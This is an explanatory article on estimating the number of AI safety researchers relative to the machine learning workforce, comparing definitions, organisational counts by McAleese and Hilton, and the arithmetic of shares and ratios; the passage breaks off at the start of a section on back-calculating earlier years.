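# AI safety researchers as a share of the machine learning workforce

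## What is being compared, and why people count

AI safety research is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including humans losing control of it. Since the mid-2010s, people in and around this small field have tried to count the people who work in it and compare that number with the far larger number who build AI systems. Most published figures are informal estimates in forum posts, essays and social media threads.

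Two of these comparisons are the best known. In a 2022 Twitter thread, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared about 100 AI safety researchers with 100,000 or more people working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared 300 with 100,000 in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*.

The two estimates, one safety researcher per thousand and then one per 333 within about a year, used the same 100,000 but different counts of safety researchers. Nobody had recounted the group Todd had in mind, so the threefold difference doesn't establish a trend. Todd's 100 was a quick multiplication of about ten safety groups by about ten researchers each, according to Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Aschenbrenner's 300 came from McAleese's own count, which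 covered a longer list of organisations and university groups plus 80 people outside them, such as independent researchers, trainees and graduate students. Those 80 alone would have nearly doubled Todd's total.

Todd had already changed the figure. In an October 2022 comment on McAleese's post, Todd wrote that the thread had been "off the top of head, and missing the last year of growth", and gave a newer estimate of 300 technical researchers, which Todd thought "more likely to be too high than too low". The estimates of 100 and 300 both date from 2022. Some of the difference comes from hiring and some from a fuller list, and no one has separated the two. McAleese's range for technical researchers was 99 to 558, which includes both estimates.

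The 100,000 figure is even less certain. Aschenbrenner started from the 30,000 people who attended the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and judged it plausible that at least 100,000 researchers worked on machine learning or AI in total, but called the same 100,000 "ML capabilities researchers" in the post's opening summary. A total for all of machine learning also includes safety researchers and people who use the methods to study proteins or predict traffic. McAleese objected to Todd's version of the number in a footnote, and would have put the capabilities side far lower by counting only people who push the state of the art forward.

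In the more recent essay *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd estimates that around 1,000 people do research on AI control and alignment and, separately, that probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI, the most capable general systems. Todd does not calculate a ratio, but these estimates imply at least one to ten, a hundred times the proportion in the 2022 thread. A factor of ten comes from the larger safety count. The other factor of ten comes from counting only frontier researchers instead of everyone in capabilities, and would appear even if no one had changed jobs.

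80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a version of the essay with notes, cites McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* for the figure of 1,000. That analysis counts roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. If that is the basis, nearly half of the people in the figure work on policy and similar questions, which most readers would not take to be research on control and alignment.

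### The terms

An AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI, though people in the field disagree about what the term covers. McAleese limits it to work on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, which excludes the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. "Researcher" is also a loose term in these counts, and McAleese applies it to research scientists, engineers and analysts.

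Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out how the numbers inside a neural network produce its behaviour), robustness (keeping a system reliable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile) and evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies). Much of this is hands-on machine learning, but McAleese also counts conceptual research, which may involve no experiments. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* defines its subject as technical work to keep future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world", and leaves out policy, strategy and the deliberate misuse of AI.

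AI governance is the non-technical side of AI safety and covers policy, law, strategy and advocacy. A governance researcher might draft reporting rules for AI companies or study how governments could verify a treaty. McAleese calls this category non-technical AI safety and includes "meta-level work" in it, such as the post itself, which estimates the field's size. McAleese considered the non-technical figure less accurate than the technical one, partly because the category is less clearly defined.

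Capabilities research is work to make AI systems more powerful or more useful. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a model, or makes one better at writing code, is doing capabilities research. Many people in machine learning apply existing methods to a business or scientific problem, which is neither capabilities nor safety research in any strict sense. "The machine learning workforce" can therefore mean anything from the research staff of a few frontier companies to every engineer who builds a recommendation system, so a figure for its size means little without a stated definition.

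Counts also differ in whether they measure people or full-time equivalents (FTEs). An FTE is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as two people but one FTE. McAleese wanted FTEs, to measure research capacity, but worked from staff pages, lists of authors and LinkedIn, which mostly list people without their hours. Aschenbrenner then compared that estimate with a figure derived from conference attendance. An ICML attendee may be a student or a recruiter, or may spend one day a week on machine learning. Comparing safety FTEs with a headcount of the wider field makes safety's share look smaller than it is.

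### Fractions, ratios and growth

In a fraction, the group in the numerator is also counted in the denominator. If a company employs 500 machine learning researchers and 40 of them work on safety, the safety fraction is 40 in 500, or 8%. A ratio may compare two separate groups, such as the company's 40 safety researchers and its 460 others, which gives 8.7%. When the groups do not overlap and together make up the whole, a ratio of R corresponds to a fraction of R/(1+R). At Aschenbrenner's ratio of one to 333, both figures round to 0.3%, but at one to ten the ratio is 10% and the fraction is 9.1%.

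Who is counted in each group matters more than this arithmetic. A technical safety researcher who trains and tests models is a member of the machine learning workforce, so technical safety staff can be a share of it. A lawyer who works on AI treaties is not a member, and neither are most people in governance, so their number can be expressed as a ratio to that workforce but not as a share of it. With McAleese's 2025 figures, using all 1,100 people as the numerator instead of the 600 technical ones raises the result by 83%, whatever the denominator.

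The best-known true fraction in this area is a share of papers. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that maps scientific literature, estimated that safety made up 2% of all AI research from 2017 to 2022. That is about seven times the proportion in Aschenbrenner's comparison. The two figures do not conflict, because ETO counted articles rather than people and included work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which McAleese's definition excludes.

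For people, write S for the number of AI safety researchers and M for a stated machine learning workforce in the same year. The safety share is then

share = S / M

Suppose S grows by a proportion g_S in a year and M by g_M. Next year's share is S(1 + g_S) divided by M(1 + g_M). Dividing that by this year's share cancels S and M, which leaves the yearly growth of the share itself:

growth of the share = (1 + g_S) / (1 + g_M) − 1

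In an invented example, a workforce of 50,000 includes 200 safety researchers, a share of 0.4%. If the number of safety researchers grows by 30% in a year and the workforce by 20%, there are then 260 safety researchers among 60,000 people. The share is 0.43%, an increase of about 8% (1.3/1.2 − 1). After five years at those rates, the share is about 0.6%, roughly 50% higher than at the start. But safety has gained about 540 researchers and the whole workforce about 74,000 people, so the gap in absolute numbers is much wider. If the workforce had instead grown by 40% a year, the share would have fallen by about 7% a year, even with the same 30% growth in safety researchers.

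The formula does not depend on the starting sizes, so a rough count can still show whether the share rose or fell, provided its author applies the same definition in both years and the errors stay in proportion. The formula does need a growth rate for each side. According to McAleese, Todd also wrote that the number of safety researchers had grown from about 30 in 2017 to the 100 of 2022, which works out at 27% a year. The share rose over those years if the capabilities workforce grew more slowly than that, and fell if it grew faster. McAleese reports only one figure for capabilities from the thread, with no starting point, so these numbers do not show which happened.

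### Why people count

Most of these figures come from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to help others that do the most good for a given effort. Its members commonly judge a problem by its scale, how solvable it is, and its neglectedness, meaning how little effort it already receives. McAleese's stated reason for counting is that the value of additional work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is.

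That proportion rests on an assumption of diminishing returns. Suppose progress on a problem rises with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so that each doubling brings the same gain. One more unit of resources is then worth an amount proportional to 1/R, where R is what the problem already receives. In a note comparing AI risk with global health, 80,000 Hours reasons that if two problems are of similar scale and one gets 1% of the resources the other gets, additional work on it does about 100 times as much good. The note adds that AI risk is harder to make progress on, and that estimates of very large differences tend to shrink on closer study. R is an absolute amount of effort. Whether the safety share is further evidence about neglectedness is a separate dispute.

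Writers also use these comparisons to give advice. Todd tells readers that by changing careers they could be among the first 10,000 people working on the risks of AI. The introductory page *What is effective altruism?* compares "a couple of hundred" alignment researchers with tens of thousands of people making AI more powerful, and recommends considering such gaps when choosing careers and donations. A rough number is often good enough for these decisions. A student choosing between two fields, or a donor choosing between two grants, would probably make the same choice whether there were 200 researchers or 400.

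People also use the counts to argue that safety is understaffed. Todd wrote the 2022 thread to rebut the idea that the field was already saturated, and Aschenbrenner wanted to "puncture the complacency" of people who assumed that someone else had the problem in hand. Writers with that aim have a reason to count safety researchers narrowly and machine learning researchers broadly, and the 100,000 figure is certainly broad. But Aschenbrenner's safety count was broad too, since he accepted 300 as plausible "if we’re counting generously". He also used the lopsided ratio to argue for optimism, because alignment could recruit from such a large machine learning community.

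## Who counts as an AI safety researcher

People who estimate the size of the field use at least four definitions of an AI safety researcher. The narrowest covers only those who work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far exceed human abilities. A wider one covers everyone who works directly on reducing existential risk from AI, including people in governance. A third covers the staff of organisations that call their work AI safety. The widest covers anyone whose research makes AI safer, including work on robustness, fairness and ethics.

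The order only roughly follows size. A count by employer can include people at a safety organisation whose own work has little to do with existential risk, and it can miss a professor who works on that risk full time in an ordinary computer science department.

### Aligning superintelligent AI

Chi Nguyen and a co-author with the username peterbarnett argued in *PSA*, a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2026, that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They published it after talking to someone who assumed that much of the AI safety community did this work. They listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, a group announced the day before; and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They later added parts of Google DeepMind. They thought most of the remaining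 safety community did indirect work such as capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy and AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do).

Nguyen and peterbarnett originally said in their title that almost nobody was working on alignment at all. They later thought this "unnecessarily provocative" and added the words "directly" and "superintelligent". They also wrote that neither of them worked on alignment and that they were not necessarily calling the situation a mistake.

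Christiano replied in the comments on *PSA* that "probably a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, which is fewer than readers might think but far more than almost nobody. Christiano had no obvious reason to want a longer list, since ARC topped the short one and Christiano considers its work some of the most promising.

The two sides mostly agree about who is doing what, but they disagree about whether work on today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones. Christiano expects much of it to carry over, including interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), research on how honesty or cheating generalises, and methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Researchers could then align slightly superhuman systems first and continue from there. Christiano accepts that such methods might break down during an intelligence explosion,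 a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself. He also thinks most people underrate foundational work.

A more sceptical commenter suggested that people trying to align today's systems will drift towards methods that only work on weak models, because those are the easiest to find. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* that RLHF works pretty well for current models but probably won't scale to superhuman ones, because humans won't be able to supervise them reliably.

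Defenders and opponents of empirical work also argued at length about trial and error. Defenders pointed out that Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked. Opponents answered that early engineers' mistakes did limited harm. An explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, whereas a failed experiment with superintelligent AI might kill everyone.

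The narrowest definition therefore depends on a forecast of how future systems will behave. Anyone compiling a list has to make that forecast to decide whether someone who trains current models to be more honest is working on the alignment of superintelligence. Commenters also questioned whether the list in *PSA* was consistent. One objected that debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, cannot scale indefinitely either, yet the list included Google DeepMind's work on it. Another asked why ARC's speculative kind of interpretability counted when research building on current interpretability did not.

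Another comment distinguished researchers who want methods that hold for AI of any ability from those who want methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The second goal may be much easier, and far more people would qualify for the list under it. Nguyen and peterbarnett conceded that they had no strong opinion on exactly where to draw the line.

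### Direct work on existential risk

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, published inclusion rules alongside an estimate of about 400 people. Benjamin Hilton made the estimate for 80,000 Hours and used these rules:

- Count full-time equivalents, and only the time that people spend on work related to existential risk from AI.
- Include researchers, engineers and other staff who seem to work directly on technical AI safety, or on AI strategy and governance.
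- Leave out people who are still learning the skills for such a job, even if they see themselves as on that career path.
- Leave out machine learning engineers who build systems that might be useful for safety research, unless that is the systems' main purpose.
- Leave out indirect work. This covers wider AI safety and ethics research aimed at other risks, as well as work on other problems, such as preventing conflict between great powers, improving institutional decision-making or building effective altruism.

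Hilton estimated the number of people in complementary roles separately.

Hilton uses "directly" differently from *PSA*. He counts governance researchers who draft rules for frontier companies, and people who test models for dangerous abilities, as working directly on existential risk. Nguyen and peterbarnett put both groups in the indirect category. A figure for people working "directly" on AI safety is therefore unclear unless whoever quotes it says what the work directly addresses.

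The rules are more precise than the data because Hilton, like McAleese, worked largely from staff lists that don't record hours. Hilton therefore often had to judge what share of their time people spent on existential risk. Hilton acknowledged this, and the stated uncertainty includes doubt about whether the rules were the right ones.

The definition based on a person's main work differs from Hilton's rules in two ways. It covers all severe risks, including disasters well short of extinction. It also counts each person fully or not at all, so it leaves out someone who spends a third of the week on safety, whereas Hilton's rules count that person as a third of a full-time equivalent.

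### Counting by employer

Finding out where people work is much easier than finding out why, and most counts based on organisations use the employer as a substitute for the work. A commenter objected that McAleese's 2025 analysis measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations, not the number working on AI safety, and McAleese accepted this description. McAleese included organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) or contribute significantly to it, and applied the same criterion to governance and advocacy.

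An outsider can check this kind of count against staff pages and repeat it a year later, but the count depends on labels. If a university group working on reliable language models renames itself a safety lab, the total can rise even though nobody's work has changed. The count may also miss safety staff who are spread across a company's product teams.

Counting by employer is also harder for broad organisations, because only some of their staff work on AI safety. McAleese guessed a fraction for each one and admitted that some guesses may have been too high. In practice, estimating these fractions requires the same judgement about individual people that counting by employer was supposed to avoid.

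### Any research that makes AI safer

In machine learning conferences and journals, "AI safety" often covers far more than existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the field should adopt this broader meaning. They write that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of catastrophe.

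Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh carried out a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed literature. Database searches produced 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential ones added another 117. After screening, 383 remained, which fell into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail when a picture is corrupted. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see the same concerns in aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering.

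The search method explains part of this result. The database query looked for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so a paper on robust classification could match because of its wording, although the reviewers then checked that each paper stated a need for safe AI. They left out most preprints, as well as discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many researchers concerned with existential risk publish first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. The review is good evidence that a large technical literature on safety exists outside the existential-risk community, but weak evidence about the relative size of the two groups.

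The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a similar position for different reasons. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They first argue that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, so it would be arbitrary to call only one of these a safety problem. Much of the field's central research, including interpretability and robustness, concerns present systems at least as much as future ones.

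Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second argument is that a narrow definition of the field affects whose advice is heard. Funders and policymakers consult the people they regard as belonging to a field, so a narrow definition can exclude useful experts before anyone has compared the merits of their work. They also argue that a wider field would not have to neglect catastrophic risks. Work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it turned out to be the best way to reduce harm.

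Even this definition leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on helping people understand and challenge decisions made about them, and on using AI to promote human flourishing. It also depends on the researcher's aim, so it excludes an engineer whose changes happen to reduce harm. A looser test of whether research makes AI safer would include that engineer.

These arguments are about how to organise a field, but a count usually has a more limited purpose. A total that includes specialists in biased hiring software is of little use for judging how neglected the risk of human extinction is, even if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about what "AI safety" should mean. The wide total is the relevant one for measuring how much of the machine learning workforce tries to prevent harm of any kind.

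In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conference venues from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They used keywords to sort the 20,690 authors into 9,634 in safety alone, 7,264 in ethics alone and 3,792 in both. Including the ethics-only authors increases the total by 54%. But even without them, the remaining 13,426 are already about twelve times McAleese's 2025 count, partly because a single paper in six years was enough to include someone, and about 78% of the authors had only one.

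Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which suggests that a count could separate the two communities fairly cleanly. But 51% of these authors had papers that matched keywords from both lists, so keywords alone would not place them in a single field.

Changing the definition between two dates can also create an apparent trend. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of AI and machine learning researchers, 68% of respondents said that the field should give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. The later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. According to its report, different definitions might explain the increase.

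### Six hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to six people. It uses Nguyen and peterbarnett's boundary for superintelligence and Hilton's rules for existential risk. The researcher in the third row works on aligning current models, and the fellow is doing a supervised project on evaluating them.

| Person | Aligning superintelligence | Existential risk | Employer | Makes AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
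| Engineer training a chatbot to follow instructions | Out | Usually out | In if on a safety team | In |
| Academic in interpretability | Out | In if existential risk is the focus | In if the group is listed | In |
| Language model researcher, one third of time on alignment | Out | Up to one third | Out | In |
| Company red-teamer | Out | Depends on the danger tested | In if on a safety team | In |
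| Fellow in a training programme | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Ethics scholar at a broad AI institute | Out | Out | Guessed fraction | Usually in |

None of the six counts under the narrowest definition, but almost all count under the widest. Under Christiano's reading of direct alignment work, at least the interpretability academic and probably the red-teamer would also count in the first column.

The chatbot engineer is the hardest to classify because there is a strong case for counting the method as safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list training language models with human feedback to follow instructions as a representative contribution to the control of AI systems. Nguyen and peterbarnett call making current models behave well "production alignment" and grant only that some of it might help with the harder problem. Hilton's rules exclude an engineer whose main task is to build a better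 product. A count by employer could include or exclude the engineer depending on whether the company calls the team "alignment" or "post-training" (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant).

Whether an academic counts as an AI safety researcher depends on motive. Two interpretability researchers might run nearly identical experiments, one to explain a medical classifier and the other to detect deception in future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that when two papers report similar experiments, only one may be framed in terms of future risk, and that the researchers who use this framing usually already accept it. Counting researchers by their stated purpose therefore partly counts people who share a worldview.

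The third case closely matches McAleese's example of someone the 2025 analysis would miss, a self-described "LLM researcher" who splits the week between ordinary model evaluation and new alignment methods. Suppose 300 such people each spend a third of their time on alignment relevant to existential risk. A count by employer would include none of them, Hilton's rules would give 100 FTEs, and the widest definition would give 300 people. As more language model researchers work on alignment part time, the choice of method will affect the total more.

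Whether red-teaming counts as safety research depends on the definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and ties it to whether a system behaves as it should in "non-adversarial environments". Red-teaming would then be security work, because red-teamers act as adversaries. McAleese, however, includes AI security and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) in technical safety. Hilton's rules depend on the threat more than the technique, so they include testing whether a model would help someone start a pandemic but not whether it can be provoked into insults.

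Hilton's rules exclude the training fellow because the programme is meant for learning. That is reasonable for measuring current capacity, but a large intake would appear in the figures only after fellows had found jobs. McAleese's 2022 count, by contrast, included some trainees.

McAleese named the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge as a broad institute whose estimated number of safety researchers could be lowered. The widest definition would include an ethics scholar there who works on reducing bias, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's would probably exclude a colleague who studies whether governments may legitimately delegate decisions to AI.

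### People who belong on both sides

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. RLHF, for example, makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful advice and more useful to customers. But comparisons of safety researchers with capabilities researchers usually count each person as only one or the other.

*When is AI safety research harmful?* describes two ways safety research can also improve capabilities. If capability means doing what the people in charge want, then avoiding catastrophes they don't want is an improvement in capability. If it means the range of things a system can do, teaching the system human preferences may require a very good model of human psychology, which would be useful for many other tasks. Capabilities research can also help safety. A commenter on *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* observed that researchers can invent a technique for either purpose and then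 use it for the other. For instance, keeping an AI agent on task is both a commercial need and an alignment problem.

*Safetywashing* (2024) provides some measured evidence that safety and capabilities research overlap. It tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks rise with the general capabilities of chat models and the computing power used to train them, and found that many of the scores correlated highly with capabilities. A developer can therefore show progress on safety on such a benchmark by building a more capable model. These correlations do not show what proportion of safety researchers do work that advances capabilities. The properties that the benchmarks measure can also matter even when scores correlate highly with capabilities, since a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer whatever the cause.

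In a discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, defenders of safety research with side effects on capabilities argued that those effects were small relative to the research's benefits. They added that ordinary capabilities work can now make models more helpful at alignment research, for example by making the models that grade other models' answers harder to fool. This second argument makes safety researchers harder to count, because some people hired to improve capabilities could arguably count as well.

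Another reply is to classify people by the purpose of their work and ignore side effects, as Hilton does with engineers. This rule is usable, but it doesn't show that the work reduces risk overall. The effect of a technical advance also depends on who receives it and what they do with it, as *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues, and a staff list doesn't include that information.

Another option is to accept the overlap and report it. In a hypothetical company with 100 researchers, 10 work only on safety, 80 only on capabilities and 10 on both. Safety researchers make up 10% of the workforce if those who do both are left out of the safety count, 20% if they are included, and 15% if each counts as half a safety researcher. The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers varies more, from 10 to 90 (11%) if those who do both count only as capabilities researchers to 20 to 80 (25%)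 if they count only as safety researchers. Counting them in both groups gives 20 to 90 (22%), but the groups then add up to 110 because 10 people are counted twice.

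## How many AI safety researchers there have been, 2015 to 2026

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers. For years before 2022 there are only isolated figures, and McAleese collected several of them but not the calculations behind them. For 2022 and 2025, people have listed organisations and estimated the staff at each. The figures for 2026 are rough judgements by people who know the field.

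### From 2015 to 2021

The figure for 2015 comes from memory. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* who was around at the time would have guessed that "at most 30 people" were doing what the commenter then considered research on existential risk from AI. McAleese's graph showed about 50 FTEs for that year, which McAleese agreed was too high. Memories from ten years ago are weak evidence, but one participant in a field of 30 people could plausibly have known of nearly everyone in it.

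In a 2022 thread reported by McAleese, Todd estimated in retrospect that there were about 30 AI safety researchers in 2017. A September 2018 tally had 37 people plus the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and another 38 people working part-time. If the part-timers worked half the week on average and MIRI had 10 to 15 researchers, as McAleese later estimated, the total was roughly 70 full-time equivalents.

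For 2020, McAleese cites a Vox article that reported about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety, and for 2021 a presentation that reported fewer than 100. In chronological order, the figures are 30, 30, 70, 50 and under 100. The drop between 2018 and 2020 is probably due more to who was counted than to people leaving, because more than a quarter of the 70 were part-time and the Vox figure excludes part-timers.

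Another figure on McAleese's list looks inconsistent with these. Of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of effective altruism in 2021, 450 were working on AI safety, more than four times the number of technical researchers in the presentation. Many of the 450 presumably worked in governance, operations or community building, or were still students. The early figures show that the field had a few dozen researchers in the mid-2010s and probably fewer than 100 full-time technical ones at the end of the decade, but they are too inconsistent for calculating annual growth rates.

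### McAleese's count for 2022

Several people published estimates in 2022. Besides Todd's 100, McAleese found one forum post that gave 100 to 200 full-time technical researchers and another that gave about 150. 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people in total were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,500.

McAleese's own estimate was an organisational count, which means listing the organisations in a field, estimating the relevant staff at each, and adding up the estimates. McAleese relied most on organisations' own staff pages, then on asking people who worked there, then on counting the names on safety publications and forum posts, and least on LinkedIn. For DeepMind, for example, McAleese counted the different names on publications that the company had tagged as safety research. This kind of count can easily be too high, because someone who helped with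 one paper may spend the rest of the year on something else. McAleese estimated that DeepMind had 20 safety researchers, with a range of 5 to 60.

The technical list had 22 rows and came to 277 researchers. The non-technical list came to 86, with a range of 41 to 203. Together, the two lists came to 363 people. McAleese rounded these figures to 300 technical, 100 non-technical and 400 in total.

The ends of the technical range, 99 and 558, are the sums of the 22 lower bounds and the 22 upper bounds, so the count could reach 558 only if McAleese had guessed far too low for every organisation. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be about 200 to 375. But they are not fully independent, because McAleese made every guess with the same idea of who counts. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list, and McAleese warned that the true figures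 could be higher for that reason.

Commenters corrected the count extensively while it was new. One pointed out that many people in the row for authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, had been counted twice. Paul Christiano, for example, was already in the row for ARC, and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the row for MIRI. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there over about six months and found roughly 80 people who did not work at any listed organisation. They became the row "Other", the largest in the table and one of the least certain, with a range of 15 to 150. The correction seems to have made the row bigger, because a second table in the same post, apparently from before the change, still lists 50 people for the forum.

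The non-technical list originally totalled 93. A commenter went through it row by row and arrived at about 55. The commenter thought that two organisations had no full-time non-technical researchers, and that several broad institutes had only a few people working on AI safety. McAleese removed the two organisations and lowered the counts for most of the institutes, for example from 10 to 4 for the research group Epoch AI. Others thought some rows were too low, and McAleese raised OpenAI's governance staff from 5 to 10 and added the funder Open Philanthropy. These changes brought the total to 86.

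McAleese and the commenter never agreed about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The commenter had heard on good authority that well under 10 of its researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept the estimate at 10, because CSET had produced more than 20 publications that year and about half seemed to concern AI governance. They disagreed partly about whether all AI governance research counts as safety research, which can't be settled by checking staff pages. The gap between their totals, 55 and 86, is a fair indication of how much careful estimates can differ for the same short list of organisations.

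### Hilton's combination of three estimates

Hilton published an estimate of about 400 people in January 2023. To produce it, Hilton adjusted three estimates to fit the inclusion rules described in the previous section, then combined them.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
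| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

For the first estimate, Hilton took the number of staff and researchers at each organisation from the database and judged how many worked directly on existential risk. The database may omit some organisations, include people twice or list people who have left the field. For the second, Hilton adapted Leech's figure for the proportion of academic computer science that is relevant, and made a similar estimate for the rest of academia. This method probably explains why the technical figure is so much higher than the other two, since a small fraction of a very large discipline is still a lot of people. It also explains why the range is so wide, because a slightly different fraction changes the answer by hundreds.

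Hilton then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

technical = (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

governance = (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

These add up to 419 people, about three quarters of them in technical work, and Hilton rounded the total to 400. The geometric mean suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, because an estimate that is twice the true value and one that is half of it cancel exactly. An ordinary average would have given a total of about 458, because the 580 would have had more influence. To combine the ranges, Hilton assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and got a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

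The first and third estimates have almost the same total, 347 and 348, but governance accounts for 44% of the people in the estimate based on AI Watch and only 23% in the one based on McAleese. The close match in totals is therefore less reassuring than it looks, and the technical figure alone is very uncertain because it depends on where one draws the line between technical and governance work.

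Hilton's result also doesn't independently confirm McAleese's, because McAleese's count is one of the three estimates it uses. The other two add new information, with one putting the technical total below 267 and the other above it. The higher estimate is the only one of the three built around academic work.

Hilton separately estimated about 800 people in complementary roles, such as support staff, by applying the ratio of staff to researchers at organisations where AI Watch had enough data. Including them would triple the total, but the estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357.

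80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the number of AI safety researchers from 300 to 400 on 19 December 2022 because it had studied the question more closely, not because the field had grown. The first figure was based on three or four hours of work. The second took Hilton about two days, and Hilton described it as an improved estimate "rather than a notable change in the number of researchers". Hilton stopped there because fields of 300 and 400 are both very small, so more work seemed unlikely to affect anyone's decisions. That is a sensible reason for someone giving career advice, but it means that nobody designed the estimate to detect a trend.

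### McAleese's count for 2025

Three years after the first count, McAleese compiled new lists and estimated 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical ones. McAleese found organisations using Google's Gemini Deep Research, then checked their websites, LinkedIn and their publications. McAleese called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess based on this information". The new tables don't give ranges, as the 2022 table did.

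Six organisations account for about a third of the technical total. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has 50 FTEs and Anthropic has 40. The evaluation group METR has 31, Google DeepMind and Apart Research have 30 each, and the interpretability company Goodfire has 29. Organisations founded in 2023 or later contribute 243 of the 604, which is good evidence of real growth, since none of those jobs can have been missed in 2022. (Some of the people in them may have been in the field already.)

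The rise in the non-technical figure, from 86 to 500, is harder to interpret. The published table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than the post's summary gives. They fall into three groups:

- 20 organisations that started in 2023 or later have 195 FTEs, of which 50 are at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's AI law.
- 13 older organisations that McAleese did not list in 2022 have 128.
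- The 12 organisations on both lists have 166, compared with 76 in 2022.

The 128 mostly reflect a longer list of organisations. Some of the growth at the 12 organisations on both lists is also doubtful. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from 4 to 25, but McAleese later offered to reduce it, and someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese also notes that more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now use the tag "AI governance", up from 45 in 2022, but researchers choose these tags themselves and the topic has become fashionable.

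Several commenters thought McAleese's estimates of the number of technical safety researchers at frontier companies were too low. He had based them on published research agendas and papers, counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that the numbers might be out of date because the companies were growing rapidly. One commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

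Universities are probably a bigger gap. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, whereas McAleese's table has 10, and added that many Chinese groups were missing. The academic also thought that other researchers might work almost entirely on safety without describing their work that way. The 2025 lists also have no equivalent of the 2022 "Other" row, which made up 29% of that year's technical count. The new total leaves out independent researchers, except for two whom McAleese lists by name.

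At least one error was in the other direction. Apart Research originally appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and a commenter wondered whether the larger number included volunteers at its weekend research events. McAleese called it a mistake, and the current table has a single row with 30 FTEs.

Most of these corrections would raise the technical figure of 604, which is probably too low, while those for broad institutes would lower the non-technical figure. The total of 1,104 may therefore be more accurate than either part.

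### Working back to earlier years

Both of McAleese's posts include graphs of the field's growth. McAleese had staff estimates only for the year of each post, and calculated the earlier points from those estimates and the organizations' founding dates. The two posts use different rules for this calculation, and the choice of rule has a very large effect on the earlier figures.

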